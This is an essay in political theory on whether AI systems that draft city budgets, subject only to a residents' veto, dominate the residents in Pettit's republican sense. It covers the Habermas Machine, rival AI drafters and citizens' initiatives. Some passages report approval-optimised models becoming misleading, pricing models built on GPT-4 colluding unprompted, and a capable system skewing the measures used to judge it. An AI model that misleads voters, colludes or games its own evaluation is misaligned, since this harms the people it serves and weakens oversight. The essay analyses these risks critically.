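The best result for approval-seeking AI comes from the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published their study of it in 2024. Members of a small group write their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. The system then predicts how each member would rank these statements and holds a simulated election to choose a winner, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains. Members can criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

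The experiments, in April and May 2023, involved 5,734 UK residents. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that participants also rated the machine's statements higher for clarity, informativeness and fairness, and that the revised statements took up criticisms from the minority. A 56 per cent preference is a modest lead, and it is less impressive if the human mediators were unskilled.

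Optimising for approval seems to work here, I suspect because participants were judging something they knew well. A person can tell whether a statement reflects her own opinion, so it is hard to win her endorsement with one that doesn't. She doesn't have that knowledge when she judges a bridge repair schedule. A transport budget includes both kinds of question, and approval is a much better guide to whether residents want night buses than to whether the brakes are safe.

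The machine also differs from a drafter because it searches for statements that will win broad agreement. That target rewards including people who object, whereas a drafter that needs 51 per cent can ignore them. Participants supply the opinions the machine writes from and then ask for changes, so they share in the writing in a way that a yes-or-no vote would not allow.

Without disputing the ratings, two critics doubt that even a mediator should aim for agreement. Volpe, as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never meant people to organise their discussions around reaching it. Palomo Hernández objects that the choice of target, training data and method of combining opinions builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for.

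Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, worries that AI summaries may lose minority concerns at a larger scale. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary may fold their concern into a vague category or drop it. The example is about summaries in general, but the Habermas Machine's success with dissent in small groups doesn't show that minority concerns would survive at that scale, because one critic among a handful of people is much harder to overlook than 200 among 10,000.

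Another difficulty, noted in *Habermolt* (2026), is that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions but does not reduce the work for participants, who still have to read, write and come back. The paper proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. The papers discussed here cite and build on the original study, but none repeats its comparison with human mediators.

### What these experiments leave untested

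The closest example of an AI drafter facing a public vote is a 2023 project by Andrew Konya and colleagues, which Lazar and Manuali describe. Participants discussed a subject online and voted on one another's statements. The project used a language model to summarise the statements that caused the least disagreement and write policies from them. Staff then chose a first set of policies, experts refined them, and participants gave reasons for and against each one. Finally, the public voted on each policy and on the set as a whole. In another project, the news organisation Rappler used a model to question people in focus groups and then suggest policy ideas for them to vote on.

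Both gave people a say before drafting began, and Konya's project put staff and experts between the model and the voters. Neither used a model as the only proposer of a government's policy.

None of the studies cited here tested an AI system that drafts binding policy for real voters over repeated rounds. The repetition could matter as much as the use of real voters. Participants in a survey experiment don't live with the policy they approve, whereas residents who approved a misleading bus budget would live with a year of breakdowns and might read the next draft more suspiciously. But if the drafter learned from the vote, it would also have learned which omissions the residents missed.

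## Whether a veto is enough to prevent domination

Suppose the city's AI drafter misleads nobody, proposes no more than the median voter wants, and produces policies that work well. Republican philosophers would still ask what residents could do if it stopped behaving this way.

### The kindly master

Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019) uses an old republican example, a slave with a kind master. The slave does what he likes, but only as long as the master lets him. Republicans say this dependence makes him unfree even if the master never interferes. In the seventeenth century, Algernon Sidney wrote that a man is still a slave if he serves "the best and gentlest man in the world".

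*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interfering means making someone's options worse more or less intentionally, for example by removing an option, penalising it or misrepresenting it. A stranger who spoils your plan by unknowingly taking your favourite seat on the metro does not dominate you.

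In 1766, Parliament repealed the Stamp Act after the American colonists complained, but it also declared that it had full power to make laws binding them. The colonists were furious about the declaration even though they had got their way on the tax. Residents whose AI drops an unpopular parking charge after a protest would likewise still be subject to its power if nothing had obliged it to give way.

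Someone can also interfere with you without dominating you. In Pettit's example, you spend too much on impulsive weekends abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. When he refuses to hand it over on a Friday night, he stops you from flying, but on terms you set.

Pettit wants citizens to have similar control over the state. In the chapter *Democratic control* of his 2012 book *On the People's Terms*, he says people control the state if their influence is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious" and pushes the state in a direction they find acceptable. Roughly, every citizen must have an equal share of the influence, it must not depend on anyone's goodwill, and it must be strong enough to work.

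Any real government keeps some discretion, so Pettit proposes a "tough luck" test for how much influence citizens must have over it. A homeowner who loses money from a zoning decision should be able to see the loss as bad luck, like bad weather. If she has reason to resent it as somebody else's will working against her, citizens have too little influence.

### The case against a bare veto

Combined with the setter model, this account gives an argument against the city's scheme:

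1. Anyone with uncontrolled power to interfere in people's choices dominates them.
2. People control such a power only if they give it a direction. Setting limits to it is not enough.
3. A sole drafter can choose freely within the acceptance set, which contains all the policies that the deciding voters prefer to the default.
4. A drafter that faces only a veto therefore dominates citizens to the extent of that set.

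With a median ideal point of 50 and a default of 30, the acceptance set runs from 30 to 70. If the default were 45, the set would run only from 45 to 55, and by this argument the drafter would have much less power to dominate.

### Is a proposal an interference?

A defender of the scheme can deny that the drafter interferes with anybody, because it only offers residents a new budget and they can keep the old one. An offer that people are free to refuse gives them an extra option without removing any. By this reasoning, a baker who charges too much for a cake doesn't dominate the people who choose not to buy it.

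This reply would be good if every resident had her own veto and could live with the default. Pettit considers a state in which each citizen must agree to every law, but sets it aside as unworkable. In the city, only a majority can veto a budget. If a budget of 70 passes, a resident with an ideal point of 35 who voted against it still has to pay her share, so she cannot decline it as she could an offer.

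The drafter can't tax her without the majority's votes, but it chooses the proposal they vote on. In the earlier example, three districts have one vote and €10 million each, two votes pass a proposal, and a district votes yes if it loses nothing. One third of the possible divisions of their €30 million would pass. All of these except the existing division leave one district with less than it has now, and the drafter chooses which district loses and how much.

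So the range of total budgets that residents would accept is a poor measure of domination. The total here hasn't changed, yet each district depends on the drafter's choice. For a wheelchair user, the relevant measure is how much harm other residents would let a budget do to her. They might let it close her only accessible stop even if they would never accept a higher total.

In another respect, the argument is too broad. A drafter that leaves out a night bus has not taken away an existing option, penalized anyone for choosing one or lied about what the options are. The omission may be unfair, but it probably does not count as interference in Pettit's sense. The same goes for the choice between yellow and blue trams. The charge of domination fits best where the drafter can impose taxes and fines or close services that people already rely on.

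### Can limits be a form of control?

Some republicans thought limits on power mattered most. John Trenchard wrote in the eighteenth century that "only the Checks put upon Magistrates make Nations free," though he also wanted magistrates to follow rules the people had laid down.

James Harrington went further in the seventeenth century, and his plan resembles the city's. As Pettit (2002) notes in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Harrington wanted a small senate to propose measures and a popular assembly to accept or reject them. He compared this to two girls sharing a cake. One cuts it and the other chooses a piece, so the first has a reason to cut evenly.

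The comparison works less well for a yes-or-no vote. The girl who cuts unfairly ends up with the smaller piece, but if a drafter's budget fails, everyone gets last year's budget again and the drafter isn't left with a worse share. Harrington's citizens also elected their senators for limited terms, so they at least chose who drafted the proposals.

Pettit himself offers a better defence. He describes three ways newspaper editors control what their writers produce. They can reject or change an article. They can rely on writers to censor themselves in advance, which is the mechanism of anticipated reactions. They also have what he calls *virtual* control over articles they leave unchanged, because they could have stepped in and are therefore partly responsible for what appears. He says that citizens who can contest the law have all three kinds of control over government.

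If that is right, residents who have approved ten budgets in a row have controlled all ten. The reply has merit, because nobody can direct everything done on her behalf, and someone ready to step in may be in charge even if she never has to. The veto also meets one of Pettit's conditions that the slave's position does not, since residents don't need the drafter's permission to vote no.

But it matters what residents can do when they step in. A rider who lets her horse choose the path can still pull it to the left or the right. Residents with only a veto can reject the AI's draft and keep the current policy, but they can't steer the draft in another direction. Besides rejecting articles, newspaper editors negotiate changes and publish guidelines, and Pettit observes that they sometimes end up looking like co-authors.

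In the setter model, if the median voter's ideal budget rises from 50 to 55, the drafter can raise the actual budget from 70 to 80. The voter has influenced the budget, but it is now 25 above what she wants instead of 20, so it is odd to call her influence control.

Pettit's reason for wanting elections as well as contestation also suggests that a veto is not enough. A government can make the mistake of adopting a policy that has no support in reasons the public shares, or of overlooking a policy that those reasons do support. In his account, contestation mainly guards against the first mistake and elections against the second. A veto can stop a budget that serves only the tram company, but it makes nobody responsible for noticing that the hospital needs a ramp.

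Even so, limits can sometimes amount to control. The passport rule is only a limit, but it controls the friend completely because it leaves him nothing to decide. Pettit's tough-luck test also allows officials some discretion. A more careful premise would be that people control a power when their limits and instructions together leave its holder too little discretion for them to resent. A veto could meet that condition if the acceptance set were small enough.

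Pettit requires that the city be pushed in a direction that residents find acceptable. By this he means that the constraints on them are ones they would support if they were willing to live with others as equals, based on considerations relevant to everyone. A majority would accept every budget in the set, but that doesn't show that the budgets meet this standard. People can accept something only because the alternative is worse, as a man does when he hands over his wallet at knifepoint.

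Some philosophers think that even his full set of institutions would not prevent domination. *The Limits of Popular Control over Government* argues that popular control cannot stop a government from dominating its citizens. If so, an elected council dominates residents too, and a defender of the AI could ask why it should meet a standard that no government meets. The sensible answer is that domination comes in degrees, and a council that residents can replace dominates them less than an AI whose drafts they can only veto.

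### When the drafter has little room

When proposals differ only on a single scale, such as total spending, a default close to what residents want leaves the drafter so little room that the median voter might well regard the result as tough luck. Republican theorists should welcome such a default. It protects minorities less, as the example of the three districts shows, because a drafter with no freedom over the total may still have plenty over who gets the money.

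Equality among subjects doesn't make them free, so it isn't enough for a defender to point out that each resident has one vote and nobody has special access to the AI. The American colonists were equal to one another in having no say over Parliament. Richard Price, a Welsh philosopher who supported their cause, said that a person under a master isn't free, however kind the master, and that this was "strictly true of communities" too.

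Equality helps the defender more if such power is objectionable for some reason other than domination. Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit discusses in his notes, thinks people should object to being made socially inferior to others, and that only the power of individuals can make them so. If the drafter is a machine with nobody behind it, no resident has to look up to it as a superior. Kolodny's view would then count in favour of the AI, though not in favour of an official who can set its goals.

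### Who would be the master?

A system built to seek the largest budget that will pass doesn't really "choose freely within the acceptance set". Between 50 and 70, it will propose 70 every time. The freedom to choose may belong instead to the people who could have given the system a different aim.

Pettit defines an agent broadly. A household robot that tidies the furniture each evening qualifies, because it forms a picture of the room and acts on it for a purpose. To dominate someone, an agent must also know what a choice is, recognise the options the person has, and be able to interfere with those options or not, as it wishes.

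An AI system that predicts how commuters will react to a fare rise seems to meet the knowledge requirements, but it is much less certain that it has wishes in the relevant sense. Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram (2022) think algorithms have no will and therefore can't dominate anyone. They argue that automation could even reduce domination, because it removes officials' discretion and the effects of their moods and hunger. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, people need a way to challenge the decisions so that the algorithm doesn't just pass on its creators' will.

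*Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024) includes an AI system's developers and the organisations that deploy it in the power relation with the people it affects. There may still be no single person to blame. Pettit argues that a state can dominate people even when none of its officials could act otherwise without risking their position, as when a judge says the law leaves her no choice. Similarly, the engineers, the transport ministry and the AI might together produce budgets that none of them could change alone.

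Perhaps nobody controls the system. Pettit considers rule by a robot that has no will and does everything citizens might wish, and he rejects it for two reasons. First, he thinks it could not keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests changed. That is a prediction about machines, and it does not fully apply to a drafter that writes a new budget from new data each year. His second reason, which is harder to answer, is that later generations would live under the will of the people who installed the robot unless they could decide whether to keep it.

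A veto doesn't let residents decide whether to keep the AI in its role. If only the AI can put proposals to a vote, only the AI can propose to abolish that role. The first residents' vote for the scheme doesn't prevent domination either. Under Roman law, a foreigner could agree to become a slave in order to live in Rome. Pettit uses such contracts to show that people can freely enter a relationship in which someone then dominates them.

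### Three drafters compared

How residents fare depends on who can change the drafter's objective. Each row of the table assumes that residents also have the veto.

| Drafter | Do residents share influence equally? | Does their influence depend on goodwill? | Do they give direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, and nobody can redirect it | Yes, one vote each | Yes, within the acceptance set | No |
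| A ministry can retune it in secret | No, the ministry has far more | Yes, within the acceptance set | No |
| A public vote fixes its objective | One vote each, though the same people may keep losing | Less, if residents can reopen the question | Yes, as far as the objective is precise |

The benevolent drafter resembles a committee that Pettit imagines, whose members decide everything by considerations that the whole community accepts, although nobody forces them to. He concludes that the committee dominates the community, however good its decisions are. The city's veto would force the drafter to stay within the acceptance set, but residents would still rely on its good character to choose well among the policies in that set.

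An AI drafter's good character might be more dependable than a person's. Pettit says that even a virtuous ruler can become corrupt or have a weak moment, because virtue can't be hard-wired into anyone. He admits that his criticism would lose its force against rulers who were incapable of losing their virtue, but calls the idea fantastical. It may be less fantastical for a machine. If engineers could build such a drafter and prove that they had, residents would no longer have to fear that its character would change. But they would still be stuck with the engineers' idea of a good transport system, even after their own idea of one had changed.

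The ministry's case is the clearest. Suppose the drafter has been proposing 50 for years and a minister quietly resets its target to 70. Residents see a larger budget with a plausible explanation, and it passes. The minister had the power to do this at will and with impunity, so on Pettit's definition she dominated residents even before she changed the target. Making the AI explain its drafts wouldn't change that. Maas gives the example of a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. He is still a dictator, even though they understand him better.

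A drafter whose objective comes from a public vote is most like the friend with the passport. When it refuses to fund a motorway because residents told it to cut traffic, it interferes on their terms. The comparison is imperfect because the person who gave up her passport spoke only for herself. Pettit criticises Rousseau's idea that an outvoted minority should regard the majority's will as its own, and a resident who voted against cutting traffic could make the same complaint. An objective such as "fair access to transport" also leaves much for the drafter to interpret. This arrangement comes closest to what Pettit asks for, mainly because of the public vote on the objective rather than the veto.

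### Critics of editorial democracy

Several political theorists have argued that Pettit gives citizens too small a part, even though he keeps elections. Some of their objections apply even more strongly to a city where citizens have only a veto, but others support the veto.

John McCormick argues in *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011) that Pettit does too little to protect ordinary people from elites, partly because judges and expert bodies would settle so many of their challenges. A citywide vote avoids that reliance on judges and experts. McCormick's own plan for the United States also includes a veto, under which 51 citizens, drawn by lot from a pool that excludes the rich and politically powerful, could block one act of Congress during their year in office. But they could also call a national referendum on a subject of their choice, which the city's residents cannot do.

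Richard Bellamy argues in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) that equal votes and competition between parties are the main protection against domination. He distrusts courts that overrule legislatures because citizens have no equal say over judges. The city's residents have equal votes but no competing parties. A party that ignores the night bus risks losing to one that promises it, but a sole drafter can ignore it as long as residents prefer its budgets to the default.

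Nadia Urbinati objected in "Unpolitical Democracy" (2010) to theories that make citizens mainly judges of what others have decided. In later work she describes democracy as joining the power to form opinions in public with the power to turn them into decisions by voting. The city separates these powers, because residents can discuss the night bus all year and win over nearly everyone, yet the ballot will contain only the AI's budget.

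In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont criticises reforms that ask citizens to defer blindly to decisions they can't influence. Her criticism applies if a city gives the veto to a panel of 25 people and expects everyone else to accept the result. It also applies to residents who approve a 900-page budget because they don't know how to judge it. It doesn't apply to residents who study a draft and reject it, so it doesn't rule out every veto.

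The European Union gives these worries some practical support. The European Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, but the Parliament and the member states can amend or reject them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, lists other checks on the Commission, including court review. He also cites the political scientists Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix, who think the EU still has a democratic deficit because it lacks effective political contestation. The city's residents would have fewer checks than the EU has and could not amend proposals.

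### Contesting what nobody understands

Rost's main argument is that theories of government have always assumed that the governors and the governed have roughly similar minds, a condition he calls *cognitive comparability*. Citizens can contest a decision only if they can tell when it is arbitrary. If an AI system reasons in ways no human can follow, citizens may keep the formal right to overrule it but be unable to use that right sensibly.

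He assumes a superintelligent system that tries to do its job and has limited authority, which human institutions could suspend and would have to reauthorise regularly. In his analysis, it still fails four of six tests for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, an expanding mandate and dependence on a single system. He thinks the other two, over public justification and domination, require new theory. Pettit's usual remedy of reforming the institution that dominates doesn't help if the power comes from the gap in ability itself.

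Rost also warns that separate safeguards may fail together. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but a legislature can still question its governor and replace her. These safeguards work independently because legislators can judge the bank's results for themselves. In the city, if the council, an auditor and a residents' panel all relied on the AI's own cost estimates to check a draft, one error or deception could get a bad draft past all three.

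Rost's argument depends on a distinction between reasoning that is hidden and reasoning that people cannot understand. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing offenders, with warnings about its limits, although the company kept its method secret. Anyone could presumably have understood the method if the company had published it. Rost expects people to be unable to understand a superintelligent system's reasoning even when they can inspect it, since a system limited to ideas humans can follow would lose its advantage.

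People can check much of what a draft contains, but much less of what the drafter left out or the problems it postponed. Some problems, such as sudoku puzzles, are hard to solve but easy to check. Similarly, an AI might search through millions of timetables in ways no planner could follow, and a resident could still see that her bus now meets her train. But she could not see whether a better timetable existed, or whether the new one would wear out the trams in ten years.

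A defender can also reply that a voter, unlike someone who brings a case before a tribunal, doesn't need reasons and can refuse a budget because she doesn't understand it. But voters who refuse whatever they don't understand lose the benefit of good drafts. Suppose residents cannot tell good drafts from bad ones, and that a good draft leaves them 10 units better off than the default while a bad one leaves them 20 units worse off. If one draft in five is bad, they gain 4 units per draft on average by approving everything and nothing by refusing everything. Approving everything remains the better choice as long as fewer than one draft in three is bad, so the drafter can harm them up to that rate without losing a vote.

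Residents might instead judge the drafter by its record, as patients judge a surgeon. Rost finds this more promising, following Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. But a very capable system could influence the figures people use to judge it, and nobody would know how the buses would have run under a different plan.

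Rost raises the objection that his ruler seems bound to fail his tests, because he takes them from theories that require citizens to understand their rulers and applies them to a ruler he has defined as beyond understanding. He answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that the failures are useful because they expose an unstated assumption. The mixed results show that an institution can pass his tests, but they don't show that an incomprehensible one could. His conclusion is therefore best read as saying that if people really can't check a drafter's plans, a right to refuse them will not give people control in Pettit's sense.

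### Drafting only to please

A drafter that aims only to get its budgets through review adapts to residents, so it doesn't seem like their master. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of a person who showers a bad-tempered partner with praise to avoid an outburst. In that marriage, the partner dominates the flatterer. By this analogy, an AI that studies residents' moods and writes whatever will keep them from voting no looks more like their servant.

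Flattery alone doesn't show who has the power, since some of the courtiers who flattered kings also ran the kingdom. A courtier who decides which letters the king reads can get his way by pleasing him, and an AI drafter that decides which budget residents see is in a similar position.

Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference because they misrepresent a person's options to her. By this standard, a drafter can seek residents' approval by moving a bus stop they want moved without interfering with their vote, but it does interfere if it mentions a route closure only on page 640 because the budget polls better that way. The veto can't protect residents from being misled about what they are vetoing.

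The case is less clear if the system never meant to mislead. It may have kept the version with the best predicted result. Models trained to win simulated votes became somewhat more misleading despite instructions to stay truthful. Pettit's definition requires interference to be more or less intentional, so a system without intentions might leave residents misinformed without manipulating them. The officials who chose its objective would have a weaker excuse, and they would be responsible for the interference if they kept using the system after learning that it produced misleading drafts.

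On Pettit's view, a drafter or ministry that could mislead residents with impunity would dominate them even if every budget so far had been honest, because having the power is enough. That power comes from being the only one who writes the drafts and knowing more about them than any voter does, not from the aim of passing review.

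## Rival drafters and citizens' own proposals

If the drafter has power because nobody else writes drafts, the obvious remedy is to let others write them too. Romer and Rosenthal left open how well this would work. They thought people who wanted low spending had the most to gain from breaking the monopoly, but that organising them could be very costly.

### Two drafters instead of one

Suppose the median voter's ideal point is 50 and the default is 10. As before, a sole drafter that wants 90 gets 90. Now the city appoints two drafters. Each publishes one budget, residents choose between them by majority vote, and then residents vote on whether to adopt the winner or keep the default. Everyone knows what residents want.

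Drafters that care only about winning end up at 50, like the candidates for mayor in the earlier example.

Drafters with ideal points of 20 and 80 also end up at 50, even if they care only about the budget and not about winning. If one proposes 80, the other can win with 21. The first can then win with 78, the second with 23, and so on until both propose 50. Each compromises because losing would mean a budget it likes even less.

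If one drafter's target budget is 80 and the other's is 90, the city gets 80. The first drafter proposes 80, which beats any higher budget. The second could win with 79, but that is further from its target than 80. The model also allows lower results, though neither drafter has a reason to start with a lower proposal. If both had already proposed 50, for example, neither could raise the budget alone, because the other's 50 would win.

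| Drafters | Budget if the default is 10 | Budget if the default is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One, which wants 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Two that only want to win | 50 | 50 |
| Two that want 20 and 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Two that want 80 and 90 | 80 | 70 |

Residents therefore gain more from one rival with opposing aims than from ten whose targets are all 80 or more. A ministry could set one system's target at 80 and another's at 90, advertise the contest as fair, and still get 80.

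Competition also changes who benefits from better predictions. Suppose the drafters that want 20 and 80 know only that the median voter's ideal point, m, is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60. Let a be the lower budget and b the higher one. Residents choose a if m is below the halfway point, so:

chance that a wins = ((a + b)/2 − 40)/20

The drafter that wants 20 gains b − a whenever its budget wins instead of its rival's. Its expected gain is b − a times its chance of winning, which is largest at a = 40. By the same reasoning, the other drafter proposes 60. The winning budget is then 5 away from m on average. If both drafters knew m exactly, they would both propose it. Opposed drafters use what they learn about residents to get closer to what residents want, whereas a sole drafter that wants the largest possible budget uses it to ask for more.

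Real competition is less effective than this. Parties compete for control of American state legislatures, but Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* found that, on 10 high-profile issues, states chose the majority's preferred policy only 59 per cent of the time, 9 points better than chance. One likely reason is that a voter who picks a party has to accept its position on everything. A contest between two transport budgets would reduce this problem, though voters would still have to accept everything in the budget they chose.

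### When misaligned systems compete

A similar result holds for AI systems that give advice. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a doctor who consults several AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each system's objective includes both patients' recovery and sales of its sponsor's drug. Because each drug has only one maker, the biases toward sponsors' drugs can cancel out, so the average of the systems' objectives matches the doctor's.

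The general condition concerns *utility functions*, which give a number for how much someone likes each outcome. Some weighted average of the systems' utility functions, with no negative weights, must stay within a margin ε of the user's, whatever she does and whatever the facts are. This allows for adding the same constant to the average in every case. Nobody needs to know the weights, and no single system has to share her aims.

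If the condition holds, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned system. This is true in every *equilibrium*, a situation in which no system can do better by changing only its own way of answering. Suppose one system switched to the answers a perfectly aligned system would give. In equilibrium, no system would gain by making this switch, so each system's utility is at least as high now as it would be after the switch. The weighted average of their utilities is therefore also at least as high now. This average is within ε of the user's own utility in both situations, so she can be at most 2ε worse off now.

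The proof requires the switch to have the same effect whichever system makes it. Collina and colleagues show that this holds if the user compares all the systems and then uses only the best one, as a city might when choosing between drafters.

The condition can be checked for the two drafters that want 20 and 80. Suppose their dissatisfaction with a budget b grows with the square of its distance from their ideal points. The average is then:

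½(b − 20)² + ½(b − 80)² = (b − 50)² + 900

Apart from the constant 900, this is the dissatisfaction of a median voter who responds to distance in the same way, so ε is zero. For drafters that want 80 and 90, every weighted average of their dissatisfaction is lowest between 80 and 90, and no choice of weights can move that minimum to 50.

But the condition is stricter than it looks. If dissatisfaction equals distance, the average for the drafters at 20 and 80 is 30 for every budget between them, while the median voter's dissatisfaction ranges from 0 to 30. The smallest possible ε is then 15, and a guarantee of 2 × 15 = 30 would allow any budget from 20 to 80. The vote would still lead both drafters to 50, so competition can work even where this theorem gives no useful guarantee.

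Most of the experiments test whether a suitable average exists. In one, a language model standing in for a person rated 1,000 moral scenarios, as did 100 versions of the model with reworded instructions. The best weighted mix of the 100 matched the stand-in's ratings with about 52 per cent less error than the best single version. When the target was real people's average ratings of films, the best mix had about 75 per cent less error. An unweighted average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single version. The researchers also compared nine models with individual Americans' survey answers, and again a mix could match a person better than any one model did.

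Collina and colleagues then simulated the competition with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually gained significantly when a second adviser joined the first.

This is encouraging, but the researchers found the mixes by fitting them to known human answers. The results show that a suitable mix can exist, not that real companies would compete as the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that the user draws the right conclusions from everything the systems tell her, and that there is only one user, or many who all want the same thing. In a city, a guarantee for the median voter would do little for a wheelchair user if the winning budget closed her stop.

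### How alike AI drafters would be

The condition might also hold if every developer aimed for what the user wants but erred in a different direction. With enough systems, the errors would average out. According to a formula in the paper, if there are ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, 415 systems are enough to be 95 per cent sure that the average is within 0.1 of the user's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the errors must be independent, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the systems share, such as underestimating how much residents care about night buses.

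There is good evidence that language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and among more accurate models, even those from different companies. The study's estimates imply that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74 per cent of their shared errors. This is a problem for a city, which would presumably want accurate drafters.

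In another experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, as ranked by a language model. Even with 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the employers had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Any competent employer would probably have rejected some of the applicants who got no interview. But the result suggests that if one drafter overlooks the night bus, its rivals may well overlook it too.

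A city could not rely on one model to check another's draft either. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

These studies used models that are now old, and they measured the models' mistakes rather than their aims. Two systems could misjudge tram repairs in the same way and still propose different budgets because the city had told one to keep taxes low and the other to shorten journeys. Opposing objectives like these keep the total near 50, and they are easier to arrange than independent errors. But they would not help residents notice a repair bill that both systems had missed.

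Rivals could also collude. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing systems built on GPT-4 settled on high prices in a simulated market without being told to collude. On a single scale, drafters with ideal budgets of 20 and 80 have little reason to collude, because any move between those points brings the budget closer to one ideal and further from the other. If the budget also covers parking, they could agree to propose one drafter's preference on trams and the other's on parking. Drafters with ideal budgets of 80 and 90 would hardly need a deal, because their preferences are already close.

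### Drafts from citizens

The city could let residents put their own drafts on the ballot instead of appointing rival drafters. Residents who do this face an *entry cost*, which includes collecting signatures, getting legal help and running a campaign.

Suppose again that a lone drafter wants 90 and the default is 10. A resident whose ideal point is 50 can put a draft of 50 on the ballot at a cost of c, measured in the same units as distance on the scale. If c is 15, it is worth her while only if the AI's budget is above 65. The drafter therefore proposes 65, and she stays at home. With s for the drafter's ideal point, m for the median voter's and q for the default, the setter model's formula becomes:

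proposal = the smallest of s, 2m − q and m + c

If c is 40 or more, the right to propose has no effect, because the drafter already gets 90. With a default of 30, the veto alone limits the drafter to 70, so citizens' drafts help only if c is below 20. Citizens' drafts are therefore most useful when the default is bad.

The formula assumes that the drafter proposes first, knows c and cannot revise its budget afterwards. It also assumes that the citizens' draft is certain to win, that officials carry it out as written, and that the person who bears the cost weighs it only against her own gain. If thousands of people share the cost, each share may be small. But a better budget also benefits residents who never collected a signature, so everyone may wait for someone else to act.

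Groups far from the median may protect the median voter better than she can herself. Suppose a taxpayers' association wants a budget of 20. If the AI proposes 65, the association can win with 36, which is slightly closer to the median voter's preferred 50. The association gains 29, almost twice the 15 that the median voter would gain from replacing 65 with 50. If making a proposal also costs the association 15, the AI can propose at most 57.5 without giving it a reason to respond.

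But whoever writes a citizens' proposal may also become a setter. Romer and Rosenthal remarked that their model suits California's initiatives, laws that citizens propose and then vote on, because new alternatives are expensive to produce there. Suppose the budget is now 70 and stays there if nothing passes. The median voter wants 50, so a budget of 30 is no worse for her than 70. If nobody else makes a proposal, the association can get 30 approved, which leaves her with a budget that is too low instead of too high.

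Even if citizens win the vote, they may not get what they proposed. Gerber, Lupia and McCubbins argue that, under normal conditions, a winning initiative's effect depends more on what officials want than on the initiative's content. If the AI system also runs the bus network, for example, it may add only one 11 p.m. bus after residents win a vote for night buses.

### What initiatives have achieved

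The best evidence comes from American states, about half of which allow initiatives. In *Are Legislators Afraid of Initiatives?* (1993), Gerber concluded from a formal model that legislators' fear of initiatives depends largely on the cost of proposing one and on what the people involved want. In *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives* (1996), she compared state laws on parental consent for teenage abortions. In states that allowed initiatives, the laws were closer to what the median voter wanted, even after she controlled for other differences.

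Matsusaka (2012), in *Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process*, tried to separate the effect of the threat of an initiative from the effect of initiatives that voters passed. He compared all 50 states on nine issues. States that allowed initiatives were 16 per cent more likely than others to have the policy that most people wanted. The difference was 35 per cent where voters had passed an initiative on the issue, and 9 per cent where an initiative was only a threat.

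The contrast may exaggerate how much passing an initiative achieves. An initiative that passes has just won a majority, so the resulting policy would be expected to match majority opinion. States that allow initiatives may also differ from the rest in ways the study could not measure. Still, the 9 per cent figure suggests that legislators respond only weakly to the threat of an initiative.

An AI drafter might respond more strongly than legislators do to the threat of a citizens' initiative. If legislators knew exactly what voters wanted and what an initiative would cost, they would always concede just enough to keep it off the ballot. They often misjudge how much to concede, and an AI that predicted votes well would do so less often. Residents would then benefit from their right to propose without using it, but the AI would concede only enough to make an initiative not worth launching.

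The threat of an initiative can also push policy away from what voters want. In *Political resource allocation*, Matsusaka and McCarty (2001) show that legislators unsure of voters' preferences may give in to an extreme group. Suppose the median voter wants 50 and the drafter plans to propose 60, but tram builders threaten an initiative for 80. If the drafter cannot tell whether residents would pass the initiative, it may propose 70 to be safe. A better prediction of the vote would show that the threat was empty. Matsusaka and McCarty also found that initiatives were more common in states with diverse populations, and that they lowered spending when Democrats were in charge and citizens' preferences varied widely.

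Governments can weaken the right to propose without abolishing it. Matsusaka (2025) reports that some state legislators have tried to make initiatives harder to use after citizens used them to legalise marijuana, raise the minimum wage, expand public health insurance and protect abortion rights. A city would have to prevent the drafter from writing its signature rules, because every increase in c lets the drafter ask for more.

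### Counter-proposals in Switzerland

In Switzerland, citizens can force a vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, twice the number needed to challenge a law, according to Swissinfo. Parliament can respond to such an initiative with a counter-proposal. International IDEA's *Which institutions can propose an alternative to proposals* explains that these usually fall between the initiative and existing law, and that politicians tend to make them when they think an initiative raises an important issue but goes too far.

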